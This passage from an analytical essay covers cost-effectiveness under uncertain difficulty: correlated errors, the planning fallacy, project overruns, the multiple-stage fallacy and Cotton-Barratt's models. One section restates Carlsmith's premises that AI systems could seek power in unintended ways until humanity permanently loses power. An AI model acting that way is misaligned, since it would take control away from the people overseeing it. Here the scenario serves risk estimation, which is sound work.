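Someone who underestimates all difficulties equally can make errors that multiply in the marginal value instead of cancelling. If the funder judges both the danger and success on the hard part of the remedy to be ten times as likely as they are, and spends the money on the easier parts, h and g are each ten times too high and the marginal value is a hundred times too high. Two of Cotton-Barratt's examples show that a single field can contain both sorts of problem. He asks how hard it would be to produce a machine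 superintelligence and how hard it would be to write down a concrete description of human values, and he thinks we do not know either answer even to an order of magnitude.

### Errors that share a cause

A long chain of estimates is safer if the errors are unrelated, because some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The log-error of an estimate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value. A log-error of 0.2 means the estimate is about 22 percent too high, and a log-error of −0.2 means it is about 18 percent too low. Multiplying the estimates adds their log-errors.

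Suppose there are ten stages, each with a typical log-error of 0.2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, their typical sum is 0.2 times the square root of ten, or 0.63, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 1.9. If all ten errors are the same, their sum is 0.2 times ten, or 2, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 7.4. For anything in between, let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. With n stages and a typical log-error of σ,

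typical factor = exp(σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ))

The last column of this table assumes that the log-errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

| Correlation between errors | Typical factor of error | Chance that the product is at least ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | About 1 in 240 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | About 1 in 17 |
| 1 | 7.4 | About 1 in 8 |

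Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors at any two stages, which would be hard to notice, makes a tenfold error about thirty times as likely. Ten stages have 45 pairs of errors, and the slight correlations add up.

Errors are likely to share a cause when one person makes all the estimates. A researcher who is too hopeful about designing a vaccine will probably be too hopeful about manufacturing it. Asking a different expert about each stage should help, unless all the experts belong to a profession that is optimistic about its own work. If everyone overestimates the chance of success at each stage by 22 percent, the product of ten such estimates will be about seven times too high, and averaging more estimates with the same bias will not reduce the error.

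### Evidence from everyday tasks

One such bias is the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned, even while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on university students with real work to do.

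In one study, researchers telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The average best estimate was 33.9 days, but the students took an average of 55.5 days, about 1.6 times as long. That average leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so it understates the delay. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had given. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could.

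Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. But about seven in ten finished after the date they had predicted. Errors that are mostly in the same direction, like these, do not average out.

Buehler and colleagues found the same thing with ordinary tasks such as writing essays and fixing bicycles. Students expected to finish their academic tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. Telling some of them beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which suggests that the students weren't just trying to make a good impression. When students in another study thought aloud while making a prediction, 71 percent of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 7 percent were about past experience, and only 3 percent were about problems that might arise.

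The same students were on average 83.5 percent certain of finishing by the time they predicted, but 43.6 percent of them did. This is close to the example of four stages that are each judged to have a 90 percent chance of success when the true chance is 50 percent. If a planner were as overconfident as the students about each of four stages, the product of the four probabilities would be about 13 times too high.

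But people who finish later than they predicted can still succeed. Three quarters of the students in that study finished before their teachers' deadline, although fewer than half met their own prediction. In the bicycle-and-essay study, nearly all the academic tasks got done eventually. The comparison with a chain of sub-problems is therefore fair only when lateness means failure, as it would for a vaccine that arrives after the pandemic.

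Buehler and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise lasting about an hour. Recalling how long earlier assignments had taken did not by itself make the students' predictions noticeably more realistic. When students also had to describe how the exercise could end up taking as long as their assignments usually did, the bias disappeared, and 60 percent finished on time, compared with 29 percent of those given no such instructions. Their predictions were no more accurate, however. They were still off by nearly two days on average, but were now too long as often as too short. A funder who corrects the average in this way removes the error shared by the estimates, but still does not know which sub-problem is the hard one.

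Other researchers have also found the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to the introduction to *Backward planning*, a study of whether people predict better if they plan a task from end to beginning.

### Evidence from large projects

Most of the students' errors were smaller than a factor of two. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the management of very large projects, has collected data on cost estimates, some of which were off by much more.

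Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, gathered data on 5,392 information technology projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from firms that agreed to share their records, and the rest came from American government agencies through freedom of information requests. The researchers could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of the projects.

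The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the mean ratio was 1.8, because a small number of projects cost many times their estimates. The worst was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that projects costing more than twice their estimate follow a *power law*. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding some ratio falls by the same proportion each time the ratio doubles. Their fitted curve has the density

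f(x) proportional to x^−2.3, for ratios x above 2

This implies that about 41 percent of the projects that cost at least twice their estimate cost at least four times the estimate, and about 41 percent of those cost at least eight times. In a normal distribution, that share would fall sharply with each doubling. The curve also implies that 12 percent of the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate cost more than ten times the estimate, which is a little over 1 percent of the whole sample. The real share is somewhat higher because the most extreme projects lie above the curve.

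An IT project has a roughly 1 percent chance of costing ten times its estimate. If an effort has ten sub-problems and each independently carries that risk, the chance that at least one has such an overrun is about 12 percent. If the ten have equal budgets and the other nine cost what was planned, that one overrun nearly doubles the cost of the whole effort.

A distribution with this shape has a mean but no finite variance, so the usual margin of error around an average is of little use. Some parts of the far tail were so heavy that even the mean would be infinite if the pattern continued indefinitely. A planner who has seen only a few dozen projects may well never have seen the kind that accounts for most of the total.

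Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated a system with 300 components, in which an overrun in one component spread to all the components that depended on it. After 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns had a tail similar to that of real overruns. This shows that connected parts can produce such a tail. It is weak evidence that this happens in real projects, because the researchers gave two components very large numbers of dependents, allowed a single overrun of up to 280 times the normal cost, and assumed that it spread at full strength.

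The sample probably makes projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached took part, and firms with good records may also manage projects better. The data also leave out cancelled projects.

Other kinds of project have larger average overruns and similarly extreme outliers. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reports a mean overrun of 159 percent for the Olympic Games and 120 percent for nuclear power plants. The 1976 Montreal Games went 720 percent over budget, costing more than eight times the estimate. *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024) cites a finding by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner that almost one in five digital projects goes over budget by at least 50 percent, and that the average overrun among these is 447 percent.

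Repetition seems to reduce the risk of large cost overruns. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares overruns in 11,011 projects. Costs exceeded the budget by more than half in 8.3 percent of "modular natives", the kinds of project that builders assemble from many copies of a standard unit, and in 18.7 percent of other projects.

### How far the evidence applies to research

A funder choosing which catastrophe to try to prevent often has to judge whether scientists will solve a problem that nobody has solved. Evidence from theses or payroll systems may not help with that judgment.

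Cotton-Barratt distinguishes such one-off problems from tasks that people have done many times. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but one could estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can do that for an economical fusion reactor, or for a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, a famous unsolved claim about prime numbers. Such problems may have no *reference class*, a set of similar past tasks whose results show what to expect. Some may turn out to be impossible, and tables of overruns leave out impossible projects because an overrun is always a finite number.

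Planners of fusion power plants have tried to work around this problem. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), there is no past fleet of fusion plants, so the British fusion programme STEP uses a mixture of nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects for comparison. This may give a sensible allowance for construction costs, but it is less helpful for judging whether a fusion plant will work, because all the older technologies in the mixture worked.

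But people are too quick to decide that nothing resembles their project. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this "uniqueness bias" and cites research in which IT managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. A scientist who says that no earlier research resembles a new problem may be right about the details and still underestimate its difficulty for the same reasons other people do.

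The direction of the bias probably depends on who is making the estimate. The planning fallacy applies to people's predictions about their own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a short computer exercise, the observers overestimated the time. A scientist who plans to develop a vaccine is predicting their own work, like a student estimating when a thesis will be done, while an analyst who asks how soon a hostile group could make a dangerous virus is an observer. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, people will tend to underestimate how hard it is to develop the remedies they are working on and overestimate how hard it is for others to create dangers. But the computer exercise is thin evidence for a claim about hostile groups, and analysts whose funding depends on a threat may underestimate how hard it would be to create.

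It seems reasonable to infer from this research that people who plan their own scientific work probably overestimate their chance of finishing in time, and that the worst errors will be much larger than the typical one. The figures do not apply to scientific problems, however. A mean cost ratio of 1.8 for IT projects does not show that a scientific problem is 1.8 times as hard as its researchers expect. Turning a guess about difficulty into a chance of success also requires a probability distribution over how hard the problem might be.

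### The multiple-stage fallacy

People can also make an event look too unlikely by splitting it into too many steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event requires, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a very small number.

Part of the problem is that people dislike sounding certain. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80 percent will give any ten-stage claim a probability of at most 11 percent. If each stage is really 98 percent likely, the true figure is 82 percent, more than seven times as high. One test is to estimate the same event again with fewer, broader stages. If the estimate rises a lot, it depends on the number of stages and not just on the evidence.

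A subtler mistake is to estimate each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. In the formula for P, q2 is the chance of the second stage given that the first has happened. If the first stage was a surprise, it should change the estimator's view of the later ones. Suppose someone thinks two kinds of world are equally likely, one where each of five stages is 90 percent likely and one where each is 30 percent likely. The probability that all five stages happen is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.3^5, or about 30 percent. Each stage considered alone has a 60 percent chance, and multiplying those chances would give only 8 percent. If the first four stages have happened, the world is almost certainly of the first kind, and the fifth has an 89 percent chance.

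This connection between the stages raises the true probability of the whole chain, whereas correlated errors in the stage estimates make the overall estimate less reliable in either direction. The two often occur together, because an estimator who is wrong about what kind of world this is will be wrong about every stage.

The list of stages may also describe only one route to the event. A pandemic could start with an accident as well as an attack, so the probability that every stage of an attack occurs is lower than the probability of a pandemic. The difference is larger if the other routes are more likely, and small if the stages are so general that almost any route must pass through them.

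The multiplication formula is still a basic rule of probability, and it gives the right answer if every q is right. Someone who complains of the multiple-stage fallacy still has to show which stage is too low or which route is missing, because otherwise they could make the same complaint about any low estimate. The belief that splitting a claim usually makes forecasts too low rests more on examples than on a systematic count of how such forecasts turned out.

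The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse mistake, in which someone lists many alternative routes to an event, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up. Ten routes at 8 percent each add up to 80 percent. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is only 57 percent, because more than one can occur. If each route is really 2 percent likely, that probability falls to 18 percent.

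### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known estimate of this kind in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the argument for this risk into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 65% |
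| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

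Carlsmith's answer was about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

Raising each of the first five premises by about 15 percent of its value is enough to double the result. That means moving 40 percent to 46, 65 to 75, and 80 to 92, and few people could justify choosing 40 percent over 46. An error in a single premise could not have made the estimate ten times too low, because even if one of the premises at 40 percent were certain, the total would rise only 2.5 times, to about 13 percent. But such an error could easily have made the estimate ten times too high, if the premise's true probability was 4 percent instead of 40.

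The AI researcher Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, thought Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises were far too low. He gave the second and third premises a joint probability of 95 percent and the last three another 95 percent, or about 90 percent for all five. Carlsmith's figures for the same five premises multiply to about 8 percent. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than eleven, even leaving aside when such systems might be built. Thorstad, another reviewer, thought the risk was much lower than Carlsmith did, so not everyone accepted the objection that six stages force the estimate down.

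The reviewers' answers also suggest that errors in such a chain share a cause. In 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. This is only limited evidence, because there were only about a dozen reviewers and the 15 comparisons overlap. But Carlsmith had asked for the probability of each premise given the ones before it, and a reviewer who had fully allowed for those would have no obvious reason to be consistently high or low. A general outlook on technology or human institutions probably influenced several answers at once. If so, the product of the six probabilities is less reliable than it would be if the judgements were independent.

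Carlsmith's premises also include both kinds of difficulty, since the first concerns how hard the danger is to create and the third how hard it is to make safe. A reader who thinks engineers underestimate every difficulty should lower the probability of the first and raise that of the third. If the first fell from 65 to 40 percent and the third rose from 40 to 65, the product of all the premises' probabilities would still be 5.1 percent. But this reader might well value safety research differently from Carlsmith, because the same money would probably remove less of the risk if a remedy is harder to find.

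## How uncertainty about difficulty changes the result

Underestimating difficulty does more harm when the funder is confident in the estimate. Suppose a funder has $1 billion and is confident that a vaccine will cost about $700 million. If it costs $1.4 billion, the plan will almost certainly fail. A funder who thought it might cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion has much less reason to change plans after learning that the best guess should be twice as high.

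### A problem whose difficulty nobody knows

Cotton-Barratt assumes that money achieves nothing until total spending reaches a threshold, the difficulty D. Nobody knows D in advance, so a funder can at most estimate the chance that a given amount will be enough.

The model is meant for problems whose difficulty people cannot guess even to an order of magnitude. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that there should be no amount X for which they see more than a 30 percent chance that D lies between X and ten times X. On a logarithmic scale, beliefs this vague form a low, wide hump. He replaces the hump with a flat line between x, the lowest plausible difficulty, and y, the highest. This is a *log-uniform distribution*, which gives every doubling of D the same probability within the range. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is the share of the range that lies below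 z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a vaccine might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to develop, and the cost is equally likely to fall in each of the four powers of ten in that range. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Spending $100 million gives an even chance.

The chance added by one more unit is the slope of this curve. The slope of ln z is 1/z, so

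chance added by one more unit = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

At $100 million, another million adds about 0.11 percentage points. At $1 billion it adds a tenth of that.

These are the chances before work begins. If researchers have spent $100 million and failed, D must be higher than that, and the funder can discard the lower half of the range. The formula becomes 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), and another million adds 0.22 points, twice as much as before. The failure raises the expected total cost, but it also raises the chance that the next million will bring success, because the model assumes that $10 billion is certain to be enough.

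Someone who cannot name an upper limit can use a Pareto distribution, which has none. It fits the beliefs of someone who knew nothing about the scale of the problem and then learned that z was not enough. One more unit then adds a chance of α / z, where α is larger for easier problems. Cotton-Barratt finds α hard to guess directly, but a funder can calculate it from m, the total spending at which success would be an even bet. The added chance is then 0.69 / (z × ln(m/z)). The log-uniform version, with half the probability between z and m, gives 0.5 / (z × ln(m/z)). The Pareto result is about 39 percent higher, and an error in m changes both results by the same factor.

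### The value of an extra dollar for fusion

If a research problem has a solution, people will probably find it eventually, so an extra dollar today mainly helps them find it sooner. Cotton-Barratt (2014) gives a formula for the value of this speedup in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. In the formula, B is the yearly benefit of having a solution, and R(0) is everyone's combined spending on the problem this year. The letter p is the chance of a solution by the time cumulative spending reaches y, not the chance of a catastrophe.

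Suppose spending grows at a constant rate c. Total spending then grows at the same rate, and takes about ln(y/z) / c years to rise from z to y. Each doubling takes equally long and is equally likely to bring success, so the chance of a solution is the same in each of those years, p × c / ln(y/z). If the solution comes in year n, when yearly spending is R(n), an extra dollar spent now makes it arrive 1/R(n) years sooner, which is worth B/R(n). Because spending grows, the values of 1/R(n) shrink each year and add up to about 1 / (R(0) × c). The growth rate cancels, leaving

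value of an extra dollar = p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

Cotton-Barratt applies this to nuclear fusion. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of finding one by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so an extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

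If reaching a 50 percent chance takes 1,000 times today's total instead of 100 times, the natural logarithm of that multiple is 6.9 and an extra dollar is worth about $14.50. A tenfold error in the difficulty therefore reduces the value of an extra dollar by a factor of only 1.5. The multiple would have to be 10^20 to reduce that value tenfold and cancel a tenfold difference in the size of the catastrophe.

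If y/z is 100 instead of 10, the value of a dollar halves. The logarithm reduces the effect of an error in y less when a problem seems nearly solved, but the formula leaves out a factor of 1 − z/y, which is close to one when the solution is far off. With that factor restored, a tenfold error in y changes the result by at most a factor of about 2.6.

Errors in the other inputs carry through to the result in full. If fusion would be worth only $100 billion a year, or if p is 5 percent, an extra dollar is worth about $2.20. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is fortunate that difficulty is inside the logarithm, because it takes the most guesswork to estimate. He also assumes that other funders do not react to the extra dollar and that the yearly benefit stays constant in present value. He thinks his simplifying assumptions put the result off by no more than a factor of two or three in most cases.

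### Confident and vague estimates

Cotton-Barratt left open what would happen if difficulty followed a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the difficulty follows a bell curve. This distribution makes it easy to compare confident and vague estimates. Let D now stand for the median estimate of the difficulty, R for the total budget, and σ for the spread of the bell curve. Before work begins,

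chance of success = Φ(ln(R/D) / σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If σ is 0.25, the funder is 95 percent sure that the true difficulty is within a factor of 1.6 of D. If σ is 2, that factor is 50. Even this is more confident than Cotton-Barratt's 30 percent test allows, since the test requires a σ of about 3.

The table shows what happens as the median estimate rises while the budget stays the same. The value of the next unit is how much it increases the chance of success, relative to the top row of the same column.

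| Median difficulty | Chance of success, σ = 0.25 | Value of the next unit, σ = 0.25 | Chance of success, σ = 2 | Value of the next unit, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7R | 92% | 1 | 57% | 1 |
| 1.4R | 8.9% | 1.12 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 3R | 0.0006% | 0.0002 | 29% | 0.87 |

With the confident estimate, doubling D from 0.7R to 1.4R cuts the chance of success by a factor of about 10.4, enough to cancel a tenfold difference in size. With the vague estimate, the same correction cuts it by a factor of only 1.3.

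The greater the uncertainty about difficulty, the larger the underestimate needed to turn an even chance into a 5 percent chance, the error that made a hard sub-problem cancel a tenfold difference in size. If σ is 0.25, the difficulty has to be 1.5 times as high as estimated. If σ is 2, it has to be 27 times as high. With a log-uniform distribution over four powers of ten, both ends of the range have to be 63 times as high.

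### The whole project and the next unit

The value of the next unit can rise even as the chance of success falls. With σ at 0.25, raising D from 0.7R to 1.4R cuts the value of the whole project to about a tenth but makes the next unit 12 percent more valuable.

The next unit makes a difference only if the budget would otherwise fall just short, so its value depends on how likely the true difficulty is to lie just above R. The bell curve peaks below the budget when D is 0.7R and above it when D is 1.4R, but the two peaks are about equally far from R on the logarithmic scale, so the curve has nearly the same height at R in both cases. The next unit is worth almost three times as much when D equals R as it is in either of those cases.

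Suppose catastrophe A is ten times as large as catastrophe B, and a government is deciding whether to fund a whole programme against A. If it confidently estimates the difficulty at 0.7 times the budget when the correct figure is 1.4 times, A's advantage disappears. Now suppose the government will fund the programme in any case, and a donor is considering adding a million dollars. A donor who makes the same mistake about the difficulty will slightly underestimate what the donation would do.

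Larger errors can still mislead the donor. If D is 3R, the next unit is worth about 5,600 times less than at 0.7R, because the bell curve is very low at R. An error of a little over fourfold can therefore cancel a more than thousandfold difference in size. With σ at 2, the same error reduces the value of the next unit by only 13 percent.

Even a wide bell curve has tails that fall faster than those of a Pareto distribution, so with σ at 2, raising D from R to 10R divides the value of the next unit by 1.9, but raising it from 10R to 100R divides it by 7.3. The fusion result, in which a tenfold error changes the value by a factor of 1.5, therefore depends on the funder believing that an easy solution is quite possible. The logarithm is unreliable for a funder who is fairly sure that a problem is far beyond the budget.

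A funder can also err by being too confident in an estimate. If half the experts say 0.7R and the other half say 1.4R, a funder who trusts them equally should not be 95 percent sure that either figure is right to within a factor of 1.6. Averaging the chances of success under the two estimates gives 51 percent. This makes the project's expected value lower than under the optimistic estimate by a factor of 1.8, which is much smaller than the tenfold difference in the size of the catastrophes.

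In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the Effective Altruism Forum writer finm (2024) warns about the extreme case, in which people use a single number for the difficulty. Suppose others will spend 100 on a problem, donors can add 10, and the estimated difficulty is 105. The donation seems certain to turn failure into success. But if the difficulty could be anything from 10 to 1,000, with a log-uniform distribution, the chance that it lies between 100 and 110 is about 2 percent. The single number therefore makes the donation look about 48 times as valuable as it is. An estimate of 115 would have made the donation look worthless, although the chance would still have been about 2 percent.

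### The evidence for logarithmic returns

A log-uniform distribution implies *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same expected progress. For a single problem, this describes only what people should expect beforehand, since the actual result is still a jump from failure to success. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that actual results should also follow this pattern in a field with many separate problems, such as medicine, because many small jumps add up to a fairly smooth curve.

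One sign of it would be steady progress while spending grows exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher claimed in 1978 that science works like this, with the number of first-rate discoveries growing linearly as resources multiply. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources. He also mentions that manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, and that quality of life seems to rise with the logarithm of consumption.

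Most of this evidence is indirect. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the pattern of drug approvals may have explanations other than researchers finding the easy drugs first, and the manufacturing example fits only if we make further assumptions about how companies learn. All the examples concern totals for a field or an economy. They make it plausible that the difficulty of problems in a field ranges over many orders of magnitude, but they do not show that a funder is right to be equally uncertain about the difficulty of one particular problem.

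A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress. If two fields are alike except that one has received 100 times as much money, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much in the neglected field under logarithmic returns, but only ten times as much under square-root returns. Choosing the wrong curve can therefore cancel a tenfold difference in the size of a catastrophe, even if every number is right.

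The pattern may not depend much on how researchers choose their problems. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of 100 problems with equal benefits, each 5 percent harder than the one before. Researchers know nothing about the difficulties, so they work on all the problems at once. As total spending rises from 200 to 1,000, the return on an extra unit falls by a factor of about four, compared with five under logarithmic returns. From 1,000 to 2,000, it falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with two. With 200 problems over a wider range of difficulties, the return falls by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000.

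These errors are small compared with a factor of ten. But the exercise assumes that the benefits of solving different problems are not too unequal and do not depend on difficulty. If one discovery is worth far more than the rest, progress in the field will jump when someone makes it. In that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the single-problem model.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that if returns are logarithmic, the fraction of a problem that doubling the resources would solve may not vary much between problems. Kwa calls this fraction "tractability". It differs from f, the fraction that one more unit removes, because f also depends on how much people already spend. For the same tractability, f is much smaller in a crowded field, where doubling the resources takes more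 money.

Kwa assumes that each doubling of resources typically adds a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 percent chance. Kwa thinks humanity could do far better than that with 1,000 times the resources, even on problems as hard as starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable would take only one doubling to solve, and important problems that easy rarely go unsolved. Most problems worth considering should therefore be within a factor of ten of the typical one in either direction, which is a hundredfold range.

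Cotton-Barratt's model supports the same conclusion. Under a log-uniform distribution, each doubling of resources has a ln 2 / ln(y/x) chance of solving the problem, where x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties. That chance is 10 percent if y is about 1,000 times x, and 1 percent only if y is about 10^30 times x. Nobody is that uncertain about a soluble problem. If a doubling has only a 1 percent chance, it must be because of specific knowledge, such as evidence that the problem is probably impossible or that every easy approach has failed.

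Within a hundredfold range, differences in difficulty can still outweigh a tenfold difference in size. Suppose the fractions solved per doubling follow a log-uniform distribution over this range, and two catastrophes receive the same funding and are equally likely. There is a one in four chance that the two fractions differ by more than a factor of ten, and a one in eight chance that they differ by that much in favour of the smaller catastrophe. The larger catastrophe would therefore remain the higher priority seven times out of eight if it were ten times as large, and always if it were three hundred times as large, as in Kwa's opening example.

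Kwa lists exceptions. Some problems, such as teleportation, have no known line of attack. Others, such as clearing a heap of rubbish, need the same amount of work for each unit of progress, so a logarithm doesn't describe them. A commenter on the post pointed out that neglect can itself be a sign of low tractability. The commenter had looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could not find any organisation working on it to fund.

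### Impossible problems and deadlines

Some problems can't be solved no matter how many resources go into them. Cotton-Barratt allows for this through p, which is tiny for something like a perpetual motion machine. Since the result is multiplied by p, the difference between very hard and probably impossible matters more than the difference between hard and ten times harder.

Failure should also make people doubt that a solution exists. Suppose the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of being impossible, and otherwise costs between $1 million and $10 billion as before. After $100 million without success, the chance that it is possible falls to a third, and after $1 billion to a fifth. The chance that the next doubling of spending will succeed stays low, at 5 percent after $100 million and 6 percent after $1 billion. If the vaccine were certainly possible, those figures would be 15 and 30 percent.

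A remedy that arrives after a catastrophe is useless, so the fusion formula, which measures the value of getting the same solution sooner, does not apply. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) instead uses the chance of solving the problem in time. For a problem of very uncertain difficulty, this makes the value of an extra unit of resources proportional to 1/x, where x now stands for all the resources that people will devote to the problem before they need the answer.

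Cotton-Barratt's example compares safety work for advanced AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses that the early case was only 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But they expected the later case to receive ten times as much work in total, and thought that work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and by 1.5 gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work would be about three times as valuable for the early case, despite it being less likely. The calculation omits the difficulty of making AI safe because Cotton-Barratt assumes equal ignorance about both cases.

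That assumption is not always reasonable. Suppose a funder can spend $100 million on the vaccine before the deadline. If the highest plausible difficulty is $100 billion instead of $10 billion, another $1 million adds only 20% less to the chance of success. If the lowest plausible difficulty is $1 billion instead of $1 million, that money adds nothing. When time is short, estimating how easy the problem could be therefore matters more than estimating how hard it could be.

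A commenter on Kwa's post gave the real example of Covid-19 vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have helped much, because distributing doses to billions of people costs far more than that. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given a real chance of success.

Cotton-Barratt discusses such bounds in general terms. Suppose a project combines a predictable task of difficulty 1,000 with a task whose difficulty could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The total difficulty must then be more than 1,000. The chance of success is zero with a budget of 1,000 and 50 percent with a budget of 1,100, so this 10 percent increase raises the chance more than any later doubling would. With a budget of 1,500 the chance is 67 percent, but it falls to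 zero if the predictable task's difficulty is really 2,000. This twofold error lowers the chance of success more than a tenfold error in the difficulty of the unknown task would.

An upper bound on difficulty has the opposite effect. People may know a slow but reliable method of difficulty 100,000 and hope to find a quicker one. Returns are then roughly logarithmic until spending approaches 100,000, where the probability of success jumps to 1.

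### Several sub-problems of unknown difficulty

Logarithmic returns to each sub-problem do not imply logarithmic returns to the whole effort. Suppose the vaccine project has four sub-problems that must all be solved, each with a difficulty between $1 million and $10 billion, and the funder spends the same amount on each. If the difficulties are independent, spending $100 million on each sub-problem gives a 50 percent chance of solving each one, but only about a 6 percent chance of solving all four. At $1 billion each, the chance of solving all four is 32 percent. The last tenfold increase adds the remaining 68 percentage points, compared with 25 for a single problem. Early spending raises the chance of success by less than a logarithm would suggest because the project fails if even one sub-problem remains unsolved.

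If the upper limit on the cost of one sub-problem is underestimated tenfold, the chance of solving all four with $1 billion spent on each falls from 32 to 25 percent. The same error in all four lowers it to 13 percent, a factor of 2.4. Both reductions are far too small to offset a tenfold difference in the size of a catastrophe. But if researchers learn that one sub-problem will take at least $2 billion, the chance of solving all four with $1 billion each is zero, however easy the others are.

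## Why very small probabilities tend to be too low and winning estimates too high

Like the planning fallacy, some other errors usually go in one direction, so a funder can correct for them in advance. A very small calculated probability of catastrophe is usually too low, because the calculation may contain a mistake. The option with the highest estimate is usually worse than estimated, because an error in its favor may have put it first. Either error can easily exceed a factor of ten.

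### The chance that an argument is wrong

Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and conclude that its probability is one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the case in which the argument is sound, and ¬A the case in which it has a serious flaw. Reading the vertical bar as "given",

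P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The scientists have estimated only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound, which they put at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that their argument was flawed.

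With these numbers, the second term means that no argument of this quality can bring the probability below one in a million, however small its final figure. Any reported probability below about one in nine million is at least ten times too low.

Subtracting P(X|A) from both sides gives the size of the correction:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The correction cannot exceed P(¬A), so it is small in percentage points if the argument is fairly reliable. Ord and colleagues compare two reports to which it adds 0.001 percentage points. This doubles an estimate of 0.001 percent but makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10 percent. At 10 percent, even the direction of the correction is unclear, because someone who learned that the argument was flawed might well conclude that the true figure was lower, which would make the term in brackets negative.

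### How often arguments fail

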